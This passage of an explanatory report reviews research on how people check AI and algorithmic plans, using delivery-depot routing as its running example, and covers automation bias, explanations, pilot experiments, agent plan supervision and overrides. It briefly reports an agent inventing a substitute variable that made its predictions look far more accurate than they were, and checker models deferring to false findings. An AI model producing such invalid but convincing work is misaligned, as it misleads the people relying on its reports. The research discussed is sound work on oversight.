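The animation and chart made people trust the poor solver too much. Without them, 5 of the 28 participants trusted the poor solver more than the good one, but with them, 13 did, including 6 of the 14 with relevant experience. Participants also felt they understood the solvers better. One took the line "clearly dropping down" as convincing evidence that the solver was working properly. But a falling line shows only that the solver improved on its own earlier attempts. The researchers had also scaled the chart so that the slope looked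 similar for both solvers, because people in the pilot study judged quality by the slope. A chart with a fixed scale might mislead people less, but it still wouldn't include the best possible distance unless the solver had a lower bound.

The second experiment had 30 new participants and a "medium" solver, whose schedules had 15% more driving than the good solver's. Ten people could only look at the schedules. Another ten could drag customers to a different time or electrician and immediately see the new distance. The last ten could do this and also press a button that put one electrician's visits in the best possible order.

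Liu and colleagues found that people who could only look at the schedules rated the good solver significantly above the poor one, but not significantly above the medium one. Five of these ten people trusted the medium solver more than the good one, compared with none of the ten who had the button. Both groups that could change schedules rated the good solver significantly above the medium one. This suggests that people can see a 30% excess in a small routing plan but often miss a 15% excess unless they can experiment.

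Experimenting works because it lets people try to find a better plan. Participants with the button found shorter schedules for five of the poor solver's six problems but only three of the medium solver's six. The medium solver's other three problems also had much shorter solutions, but participants didn't find them, so failing to improve a plan by hand is weak evidence that it is good. One participant found a schedule 3.8% shorter than even the good solver's.

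These groups were small, the participants lost nothing if they trusted the wrong solver, and the largest problem had 15 customers. Moving parcels by hand would reveal much less about a 200-van plan. Participants without relevant experience also spent significantly longer on each schedule when they could change it. Still, a depot buying a planner should prefer one that lets a dispatcher change a route and immediately see the new cost and any broken constraints. The depot should give little weight to an animation of the search. In a separate review of interactive tools, Liu, Dwyer and colleagues recommended showing a gallery of solutions and letting users compare them side by side, which most of the tools did not support well.

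### When explanations make checking easier

These results fit a theory from *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), which argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. The explanation doesn't have to describe how the software reached the answer. For example, if software reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can follow the path and see whether it crosses a wall.

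Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments to see whether people working with software did better than either the people or the software alone. They did better in all five cases where the explanation allowed people to verify the software's answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the explanations may have made no difference, because people did just as well with only the software's answer and its confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were known.

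Suppose an AI recommends one of a maze's three exits as the closest. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the path to that exit would help very little, but that drawing the shortest path to each of the three would help a lot. A delivery route on a map is like the single path. It lets a dispatcher check whether the van can make the journey, but not whether a better journey exists. A real depot has too many possible plans to draw them all, so the dispatcher has to compare the recommended plan with a lower bound or a few good alternatives instead.

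Fluent reasons can mislead a dispatcher who is judging whether a plan is good enough. "Van 12 goes north first to avoid the morning traffic" sounds equally sensible whether the route is good or bad. The dispatcher could check it by asking how long the route would take if the van went south first.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested more directly how the effort of checking affects people's reliance on AI. Across five experiments, 731 participants had to find which of four exits from a maze was correct. Simulated software suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, roughly as often as people working alone. The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

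Highlighting the suggested path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. According to the researchers, this is because checking a highlighted path takes about as much effort as solving a small maze, but much less than solving a large one. Written directions for the same path, such as "left, up, right", did not reduce over-reliance at any size.

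Presentation mattered a great deal. None of the 15 people who saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall accepted a wrong answer. The group was tiny, but the idea is easy to copy, for example by marking every late stop on a route in red. In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

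Checking a maze path is closer to checking whether a plan is feasible than to judging how good it is, because a wrong path always broke a visible rule. The maze results support the claim that people check more when checking is easy, but they don't show that any explanation would help a dispatcher notice a plan with 8% too much driving.

### Evidence from factory inspection

A study at a Siemens electronics factory seems to contradict Fok and Weld. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers to inspect 200 product images each. All of them saw a picture of a faultless product and a quality score from the software. Some also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the score. Fok and Weld list several experiments in which similar highlighting failed.

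At the factory it worked very well:

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Defective products caught | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Wrong software predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Correct software predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Seconds per image | 5.01 | 4.88 |

The workers became more accurate with no significant difference in time. Most workers with the heatmap also outperformed the software alone.

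The heatmap probably helped because it shows the worker where to look, and a missing component is visible once someone looks there. If so, the heatmap did make checking easier, and the result supports the theory. But no result can count against the theory if researchers can decide after an experiment that any explanation that helped must have made checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately varying how hard it was to check and predicting the effects in advance.

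Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions, with more mixed results. Heatmaps again improved overall accuracy, but the share of lesions that the radiologists caught stayed at 90.4%, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the software's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without. An explanation can therefore raise average accuracy while making people less likely to correct the software's mistakes.

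Highlighting is more likely to help a dispatcher find a late stop or an overloaded van than to reveal why a route plan is expensive. A heatmap can mark a missing component in a product image, but the waste in an expensive plan may be spread across 200 routes.

### Explanations from language-model planners

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot carrying balls between rooms. A conventional planner was always right, and GPT-4o was right half the time. Participants judged two plans from each version of the software. Without explanations, they judged an average of 1.52 of GPT-4o's two plans correctly, and explanations raised this significantly to 1.76. Explanations did not significantly change how much people trusted the planner.

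This is much weaker evidence for explanations than it appears, because the explanations stated whether the plan was correct and participants saw them before deciding. Participants without explanations had to decide before learning the answer. The improvement mostly shows that people do better when told the answer, and even then they misjudged about one plan in eight. If a real planner could detect which of its plans were wrong, it could fix them before showing them to the user.

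In another version, participants chose a step from which GPT-4o would rewrite the plan. Their accuracy fell to 1.38 out of two and their trust rose slightly, though neither difference was significant. People may have made better judgements about the electricians' schedules because they could see the total distance change after every edit. In the robot study, participants got a revised plan from the same unreliable model, with no independent measure of whether it was better. A dispatcher who asks a chatbot to "improve" a route should have other software recalculate the cost and check the constraints before and after the change.

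### Showing how uncertain the figures are

A plan's cost and finishing times are forecasts, so a planner can show a range instead of a single number. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this with 51 drivers for ride-hailing and delivery apps. The drivers used a tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. Some saw only an average, while others saw a range from a bad week to a good one, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings.

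Ranges increased drivers' trust, although the researchers had expected them to reduce it by making possible errors more visible. More detailed estimates and cautious wording, such as "on average, based on historical data", also made drivers more willing to rely on the tool, even when they didn't trust it much. That willingness is a reason for caution, because such wording doesn't make an estimate more accurate. The study measured trust and reliance, and only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days.

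A dispatcher can test whether a planner's time ranges are accurate by counting how many vans finish outside them. If each van's range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of its predicted finishing times, about one van in five should finish outside it. With 200 vans, that is about 40 a day. The count should cover several weeks, since one traffic jam can delay many vans at once. If 80 vans a day finish outside their ranges, the ranges are too narrow, and the dispatcher should allow more spare time than the planner suggests.

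## Arranging the review so that errors are noticed

A dispatcher can have all the right figures on the screen and still miss a fault, because nobody looks at everything in front of them. What people look at depends partly on when the software shows its answer. An experiment with airline pilots more than 30 years ago shows how this happens.

### Thirty pilots and four storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to decide what an aircraft already in the air should do about bad weather ahead. They randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning program. After training, every pilot worked through the same four cases while thinking aloud.

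All three versions had the same weather maps and calculated the fuel and time for any route. In the sketching version, pilots built a route by clicking waypoints one by one. The second version added a search tool. Pilots set the most turbulence and rain they would accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits. The third version had both tools, but it also started each case by showing a route that, according to the forecast, would avoid all turbulence and rain.

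| Case | Choice | Sketching only | With search tool | With automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer's northern route, a reasonable one | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | A slower southern route | 4 of 10 | At most 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 3 | The computer's eastern route, a poor one | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | The northern route, shorter but closer to the storm | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

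In Case 1, thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, and all 30 pilots went around them to the north. Most pilots who had a computer-generated route took it. Six of the ten sketchers flew farther north to keep more distance from the storm. Four sketchers had also drawn a southern route for comparison, while none of the other 20 pilots had drawn routes in both directions. All the chosen routes were acceptable, so the case shows that the software changed the pilots' choices but not that it made those choices worse.

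In Case 2 the computer helped. The storm between Oakland and Joliet, Illinois, looked smaller at its southern end, but there were headwinds on that side. The four pilots in the sketching group who went south used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind map.

The researchers chose Case 3 because the computer's advice was bad. The program treated the forecast as certain, so on a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio it suggested passing between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together. Four of the ten pilots who saw this route at the start accepted it, compared with one of the ten sketchers. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, says that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment".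 That is strong wording for a difference between four pilots and one, because a gap at least this large between two groups of ten would occur about 30% of the time even if the designs made no difference. The differences in Cases 1 and 2 are much less likely to be due to chance.

Case 4 had no clearly right answer. The southern route used about 2% more fuel but kept farther from a storm that was moving northeast, and pilots disagreed about whether the added safety was worth the extra fuel.

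### Why the first suggestion matters

In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots given an automatic route suggestion still worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five who sketched routes and three who used the search tool. Several looked at a western route, saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the eastern route without considering what would happen if the storms beside it moved. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

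According to the pilots' comments in Case 1, those who sketched a northern route had to decide at one waypoint whether to turn towards the destination or keep going along the top of the storm. They had to zoom in to decide, and then saw that the turn passed close to the forecast storm. Some wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. The pilots who took the computer's route mostly looked at the finished line on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine. They had access to the same weather data, but nothing in the task made them look closely at that point.

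A finished delivery route can hide a problem in the same way. A dispatcher who builds van 12's route stop by stop has to consider whether the van will reach the pharmacy, at stop 41, by noon. If the planner draws the whole route on a map, the dispatcher sees 62 dots in a sensible-looking loop and may not think to check the pharmacy's arrival time.

Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between pilots' performance and their flying hours or type of experience. All 30 pilots were professionals, so the experiment can't show how beginners would have done, but it suggests that a company can't rely on seniority to protect it from a poor recommendation.

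Airline dispatchers' work is closer to that of the depot's dispatcher. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment with 27 of them in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, reports on the pilots and dispatchers together and concludes that an early suggestion affects how people understand the situation and judge the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly push them towards a poor decision.

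However, in a six-month trial of route-planning software at Alaska Airlines, dispatchers accepted only 32% of the suggestions, according to Aerospace America. That rate doesn't show whether they rejected the right ones. Fortune (2021) describes one reason for refusing. The software might send a flight towards a dangerous storm because it predicts that the storm will be gone by the time the aircraft arrives, and the dispatcher might not be comfortable with that. This is very close to the fault in Case 3.

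### Automation bias in other fields

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, such as when a dispatcher accepts a bad route from the planner. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it, such as when a dispatcher overlooks a late stop because no warning appeared.

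*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled by wrong AI ratings. The 27 radiologists read mammograms from 40 cases, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong rating. Wrong ratings cut the share of correct readings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

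The effort needed to correct a mistake also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. Many approval screens add this extra effort. If a dispatcher can accept a route with one click but has to choose a reason code and fill in a form to reject it, the company is paying for a review while discouraging the dispatcher from rejecting bad routes. Accepting and rejecting should take about the same effort, and the dispatcher can add reasons after the vans have left.

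### Rare faults, fatigue and time pressure

At the depot, four of the 200 routes are faulty on a typical day, so a dispatcher who approved everything unread would be right 98% of the time. Faults this rare make it hard to stay alert. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output where errors have serious consequences, cites Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's "Rare items often missed in visual searches". Checking a route involves more than visual search, but scanning a list of arrival times for a late one is a similar task.

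If reviewers catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rare, fewer reviews are worth their cost. At the depot, if the detection rate falls from 65% to 40%, the break-even fault rate rises from about 0.6% to 1%. A company that measures detection with a test in which half of the routes are faulty will therefore probably overestimate how much its reviews are worth on an ordinary morning.

False alarms cause the opposite problem, which researchers call disuse. People start to ignore a warning that is usually wrong. In the earlier example, even fairly good flags marked ten sound routes for every two faulty ones. The dispatcher should know this ratio in advance, because someone who expects every flag to be right may stop trusting them after the first five flags.

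*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports that earlier experiments have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on software, and that the effect may depend on the task. It also notes that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, perhaps because the software's output is hard to verify. At the depot, 36 seconds per route is too little for a proper check, whether or not the hurry increases bias.

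Fatigue is just as hard to judge from these experiments. Layton and colleagues gave each pilot only four cases, whereas someone reviewing routes might approve them every morning for a year. A depot can plant known faults at the beginning and end of a shift and compare the detection rates.

### When people edit and supervise an agent's plan

With a language-model agent, the user can edit the plan instead of approving a finished one, and then supervise the agent as it carries out each step. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of involvement with 248 people recruited online.

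All participants worked on the same six everyday tasks in a simulation: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. An agent built on GPT-3.5 first wrote a plan and then turned each step into an action, such as a payment. The researchers chose three tasks with sound initial plans and three with flawed ones. They randomly assigned participants to four groups, which could edit the plan, supervise its execution, do both or do neither. Supervisors could approve each action, give the agent feedback or specify a different action.

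The table shows how often the final result was correct.

| Task | Initial plan | No involvement | Editing only | Supervising only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | Sound | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | Sound | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
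| Trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

People who could both edit the plan and supervise the agent did best on average, but the overall differences were not significant. Involvement clearly helped when there was a specific mistake people could fix. In the currency task, the initial plan combined two transactions in one step and the agent carried out only one of them, but people who could edit the plan could split the step. In the trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the instructions, and people supervising it could choose another.

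Editing also damaged plans that were already good. On the alarm task, people who could edit the plan succeeded significantly less often than those who couldn't. This is the harm from false alarms in the review rule, and it can cancel out the benefit of catching real faults.

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. On average, trust was calibrated about 50% of the time in all four groups, so neither editing nor supervising improved calibration.

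The results for individual tasks look worse than this average. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, about 13% distrusted the flawed plans and about 13% the sound ones, so their trust gave almost no information about which plans were flawed. This comparison is a little unfair to them, because some flawed plans still led to the right result. With no human involvement, the agent succeeded 78% of the time on the credit card task despite its imperfect plan. But the unedited currency plan never worked, and at least 80% of the people who had to use it trusted it.

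The plans looked orderly and covered most of what the task required, which probably explains some of this trust. One participant left most of the default plans alone because "they looked fine". People who took any part in a stage also felt less confident about it, and taking part increased their workload.

GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so the success rates are out of date. The failure to notice flawed plans is more likely to still apply, since newer models write plans that look even more convincing. However, a depot's dispatcher would know more about vans than these participants knew about the agent's actions, and would have more to lose from a mistake than a five-pence bonus.

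Knowledge of the job can change how people review an agent's work. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use an agent for 30 minutes to predict which employees would leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, and the agent tended to invent a substitute that made its predictions look far too accurate. Eleven of the 20 final reports contained this error. Participants who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid work. Experts more often divided the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, so they finished less. The study is too small to show how much expertise helps, but it suggests that a manager who rewards dispatchers for the number of routes they approve will discourage careful checking.

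### Forming a view before seeing the plan

An early suggestion affects what people examine, so one remedy is to delay it. In a commit-first review, the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the software's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Commit-first review is a cognitive forcing function, a method that makes people stop and think before they accept advice.

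The pilots who sketched their own routes thought more about uncertainty in Case 1, and only one chose the bad route in Case 3. But four chose a slower route in Case 2, and in Case 3 one pilot flew around the eastern side of the storms, using 24% more fuel than the western route needed. These pilots never saw a computer-generated route, so the experiment didn't test sketching a route first and then comparing it with the computer's. Doing both should keep more of the benefits of each.

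People who commit to an answer before seeing AI advice may still change it to match wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with people at the United States Military Academy. Participants first identified something themselves and then saw AI advice that could contradict them. In both groups, the rate of switching to match wrong advice was below 10%. This is much lower than the radiologists' error rates, but the tasks are too different to conclude that committing first explains the difference.

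Drawing even one 62-stop route by hand would take far longer than the ten minutes available for checking it. Instead, the dispatcher could write down a few predictions before opening the plan, such as which areas will be slow today, which customers have awkward deadlines, and roughly how many vans the north of the city needs. If they expect 14 vans there and the plan has nine, they have a specific reason to look more closely. Making these predictions takes perhaps five minutes for the whole depot, half the time of one careful check. This adaptation of the method is untested, and it will only find faults large enough to contradict a rough guess.

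### Showing two alternatives

Layton and colleagues suggested showing pilots the best route in each direction, such as one north of the storm and one south of it. Choosing between them would require the pilot to look at the weather. They didn't test this, and they warned that people might consider only the routes shown and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor.

The alternatives have to differ in ways that affect the decision. Two eastern routes a few miles apart would not have helped anyone in Case 3. The program could find the western route only if the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain. At the depot, the planner could solve the problem once with four minutes per stop and again with five. If the second plan needs six more vans, the dispatcher can see that the choice depends on the stop time and can check that figure.

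Software companies already offer something similar. Kalitta Air's *Transforming Flight Planning* (2026) describes a system that fully calculates several routes for a dispatcher to compare, where dispatchers previously relied on estimates. This shows that the approach is practical for a single flight, but not that dispatchers catch more errors with it. Producing two plans for a whole depot doubles the computing time and the amount to read, so the planner should show only the routes that differ most between them.

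### Highlighting changes

Highlighting takes less effort and is especially useful when a plan changes during the review. Suppose the dispatcher has checked eight routes and asks the planner to fix a ninth. The solver may move parcels between vans and alter three of the routes already approved. Unless the screen marks those three, the dispatcher will release routes that nobody has checked in their current form. The software can find every such change exactly, so it should mark them all instead of leaving the dispatcher to spot them from memory.

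Highlighting some routes also draws attention away from the others, which encourages errors of omission. Highlights, like flags for changes from yesterday, leave long-standing faults unmarked, so the dispatcher should also check a few unmarked routes.

Highlighting the data behind a plan can be more useful than highlighting the plan itself. Some pilots in Case 3 chose the first part of their route using the forecast map when they should have used the current weather, apparently without realising which map was on the screen. Layton and colleagues recommended making this kind of information impossible to miss. A depot could do the same with the age of its data, for example by displaying a large notice on Wednesday that the planner is still using Tuesday's list of working vans.

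### Small batches

Breaking the review into batches might limit fatigue, but none of the experiments above tested this. The dispatcher could check four routes at a time and take a five-minute break between batches. Two breaks would take ten minutes, leaving time for 11 careful checks instead of 12. To catch as many faults as before, the dispatcher's detection rate would have to rise from 65% to about 71%. That seems possible, and a depot could test it in a few weeks by alternating between reviews with and without breaks.

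The dispatcher should group routes that affect each other. If two vans need the same charger at six in the evening, putting their routes in different batches makes the conflict harder to see.

### Adding a second person

Two reviewers who each catch 65% of faults would together catch about 88% if their mistakes were independent, because both would miss the same fault only about 12% of the time (0.35 × 0.35). But people tend to miss the same difficult faults. Suppose 70% of faults are easy and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while 30% are hard and each reviewer catches only 7%. Each reviewer still catches about 65% overall, but together they catch only about 73%.

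With the earlier figures and 2% of routes faulty, an independent second check of the same route saves about €9 on average and costs about €8. If the reviewers' misses overlap as much as in the example, the saving falls to about €3, so the second check loses money. Reading a route that nobody has checked still gains about €18. A depot with 188 unread routes should therefore have the second person read 12 of them. A second check makes more sense for decisions where a fault costs far more than €2,000.

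A second reviewer is most useful if they know things the first doesn't. Layton and colleagues proposed letting the flight crew and the dispatcher look at each other's routes. At the depot, the driver is the natural second reviewer.

The second person should also reach a verdict before learning the first person's. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave people medical advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made people significantly less accurate whichever label it had. A respected colleague's "Checked, looks fine" could therefore mislead the second reviewer as much as the planner's recommendation.

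### Approving only the steps that matter

An agent that repairs late routes might take 40 steps per repair, such as looking up a van's position or comparing two drivers' remaining hours. With 30 repairs a day, a dispatcher who has to approve every step will get 1,200 requests. If only two steps in each repair have consequences outside the software, such as giving stops to another driver and messaging customers, the dispatcher needs to approve only those 60 steps a day and has a realistic chance of reading each request.

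Too many approval requests also lead people to turn them off. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues note that agent software increasingly makes it easy to waive approvals and suppress interruptions. A company should decide for itself which approvals a dispatcher can waive, so that a busy dispatcher can't turn off the important ones along with the trivial ones.

The experiment by He and colleagues gives some support for choosing carefully when to ask the user to check an action. Supervision significantly improved the results for the trip to Japan, where the crucial step was choosing an itinerary. But more than three quarters of the supervised trips still ended with a wrong result, so asking at the right moment is not enough if the user doesn't compare the proposed action with the instructions. The request should show both side by side.

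A user also can't catch a missing step by approving the steps an agent proposes. In the currency task, the people who could only supervise were able to inspect every action, but none of them got a correct result because the agent never proposed the second transaction. Similarly, if an agent never proposes telling a customer about a delay, the dispatcher has no request to review. After the last step, the dispatcher therefore needs to compare what has changed with what the repair was supposed to do.

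### Using a second AI as the checker

A second AI doesn't get tired and can read all 200 routes before the dispatcher has finished the first. The experiments on routing errors showed that an AI can catch broken constraints very reliably if it writes and runs programs to test them. A fresh session can also find rules that the first agent left out. The second AI can compare the plan with drivers' notes and customers' emails too, which an ordinary constraint checker can't read.

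How well this works depends on what the checker sees first, as it did for the pilots. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave AI agents pairs of plans that differed only in which record to look at first. Switching that record shifted the agents' choice by 60 to 99 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of task. When the agents had no plan, the order of a list also mattered greatly. These agents were carrying out plans, not checking them, but a checker that starts by reading the planner's reasoning may well overlook the same records the planner did. It would be safer to give the checker the orders and rules first, have it list what could go wrong, and only then show it the plan. *Trusting the Tool* tests a commit-first method of this kind on language models that check software for security flaws.

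Language models can also defer to false claims. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* tested this with agents that had already stated a position. In its pilot study, how much they deferred depended on the supposed source of the false finding. A company should therefore avoid telling the checker that a plan comes from a trusted optimiser or that a senior dispatcher has approved it.

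*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that models given a specific task can leave out safety-critical signals that they would otherwise report. For example, a model asked to check only delivery times might read a note about a low bridge on the route and not report it. Running the model again with an open question, such as "What could stop this van from finishing its round?", is an easy precaution, though it will produce more false alarms.

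None of this helps with errors that the planner and checker share. If both use four minutes per stop and the true figure is six, both will calculate that the van finishes on time. Using a model from another company may reduce the mistakes that come from similar training, but it doesn't correct the data. Suppose the checker catches 90% of the faults that its information can reveal, but half of all faults come from wrong data or missing rules that it shares with the planner. It then catches only 45% of all faults, but a dispatcher who reads that it found no problems can easily think it catches 90%.

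The faults that remain are also rarer and harder to see. Such a checker leaves about two of the depot's four faulty routes among the 200, and neither program flags them. Rereading the same routes in the same way would waste most of the dispatcher's two hours. The dispatcher should instead check facts that neither program has access to, by ringing a driver about the loading bay, comparing yesterday's stop times with the planner's and finding out whether the street market is on.

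## Deciding when and how to override

Suppose a driver tells the dispatcher by phone at 5:40 that roadworks will block a bakery's loading bay until ten every morning this week, and the plan sends van 13 there at half past eight. The planner's data doesn't include the roadworks, so the dispatcher should override the plan, which means changing or rejecting it. Now suppose the dispatcher feels that van 14's route should start in the south. The planner had the same orders, map and traffic forecast as the dispatcher, and it compared far more routes than a person could. Without new information, the dispatcher should probably keep the route.

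### A fact or an opinion

The main test for an override is whether the reviewer has information that the planner lacks and that would change the decision. Reviewers can apply this test by trying to state their reason in a form that could be entered into the planner. For example, "the bay is blocked until ten" can be entered as a time window, but "this route looks wrong" is too vague to enter. A feeling that something is wrong is still a good reason to look closer, because experienced dispatchers can notice a problem before they can name it, but they should find the problem before they change the route.

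The information must also be something not already included in the software's forecast. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 cases of cola a week, and the software forecasts 150 for next week because its data already includes a promotion. If the manager hears about the promotion and adds another 50%, the shop orders 225 cases. This counts the promotion twice, so the shop may have 75 cases left over.

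People often override plans without having any private information. *Report on ‘Bringing Algorithms to Practice’* (van Jaarsveld, Spiliotopoulou and Tan, 2024) describes a game in which 150 people ordered parts, assembled phones and game computers, and shipped them to customers. The players earned more money for higher scores. In some rounds they could apply a plan from a neural network with one click. The game drew demand at random, so players had no information about it that the software lacked.

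Players used the software's plan unchanged in only about half of the rounds, and the further they departed from it, the lower they scored. Having the plan available improved scores only for players with less practice. The players couldn't ring a driver or a supplier, so the game is a fair test of overriding on opinion alone, but it is weak evidence about dispatchers who can make those calls.

People also differ greatly in how well they override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When overriding, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with most of their overrides no better than random, while the other 10% did better than the algorithm. The evidence suggests that the better judges used more relevant private information and reacted less to striking events. Bail decisions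 are very different from delivery routes, but a depot could easily have the same mixture of reviewers. A depot that looked only at the average result of overrides might stop the one dispatcher who overrides well from doing so.

### Buyers who kept slow-selling car parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) provides the strongest field evidence on private information. It tested whether buyers at a company that sells replacement car parts across the United States were right to reject software's advice about which products to stop stocking.

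George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* explains why these decisions are hard. A car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which don't fit other models. Customers need parts immediately and will go elsewhere if the shop doesn't have them. Demand for each part is so low that the car-parts company sells through its stock only about once a year. Its software used local car registrations, the weather and each product's sales history to flag underperforming products for removal. The buyers rejected more than half of these suggestions.

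For 12 months, the company followed the buyers' overrides in randomly chosen shops and ignored them in the rest. The trial covered more than 30,000 products. Random assignment matters because buyers presumably defend the products they think will recover. Comparing those products with the ones they agreed to drop would have mixed up the effect of the override with differences between the products.

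Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but increased it by more than 23% for parts new to the market. The overall effect was negative because most of the parts were mature or in decline, and the software made better decisions about those.

Interviews with the buyers suggested a reason. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts through a dealership, which buys them from manufacturers such as Bosch. The manufacturers so learn which parts are in demand before independent shops have much sales history. Buyers talk to these suppliers all the time, but the software has no access to those conversations. This explanation fits the results well, but the trial didn't test it, for example by checking whether the buyers with the best contacts made the best decisions.

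It would be sensible for this company to let buyers override removals of new products, but to require a specific fact before they override removals of older ones. George Mason University suggests going further and having buyers choose the products while the algorithm decides how much of each to send to each shop.

### When new products mislead people

Having people always handle new products would be a mistake elsewhere. In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) report an experiment at a multinational consumer goods supplier that forecasts demand for one of China's largest online retailers. They randomly assigned 1,888 products to three groups for 50 weeks. The software forecast demand for the first group alone. The company's 15 forecasters could intervene at two of the six steps in the process for the second group, and at all six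 for the third.

The table shows how the forecast error changed compared with the software working alone. "New" means the product had been on sale for less than six months.

| Forecast | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
|---|---|---|
| New products, two weeks ahead | +25% (not significant) | +147% |
| New products, 13 weeks ahead | −12% (not significant) | +113% |
| Established products, two weeks ahead | −39% | +10% (not significant) |
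| Established products, 13 weeks ahead | −15% | −51% |

People who intervened at every step more than doubled the forecast error for new products, but halved it for long-range forecasts of established ones. The results for car parts were nearly the opposite.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups knew different things. The car-parts buyers could talk to suppliers who had already seen demand for a new part. The forecasters could ask colleagues about marketing or production, but the software already had the retailer's demand signals and scheduled promotions. With little sales history, the forecasters may have mistaken random ups and downs for real patterns. The tasks also differed, since deciding whether to keep a product is easier than predicting how many the retailer will sell. And the results come from the experiment's final week, in April 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted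 shopping.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* uses data from a large retailer and reports results closer to those of the car-parts trial. Managers there could improve forecasts by overriding selectively when historical data were limited or uncertainty was high, but could make forecasts worse when they had poor incentives or were under pressure from others. A product's age is therefore a weak guide. It is better to ask where the reviewer's information comes from and whether the planner already has it.

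The size of a change can also help the reviewer decide whether to make it. Revilla and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made small adjustments to a model's forecast because they mistook noise for a signal, and often made the forecast less accurate. Changing an order from 100 cases to 103 rarely reflects a specific fact, while a heatwave or a cancelled event usually calls for a bigger change. A big change isn't evidence of good information either, as the scores in the planning game show. The reviewer should be able to say why the change is 40 cases and not 10.

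### Ordering more and ordering less

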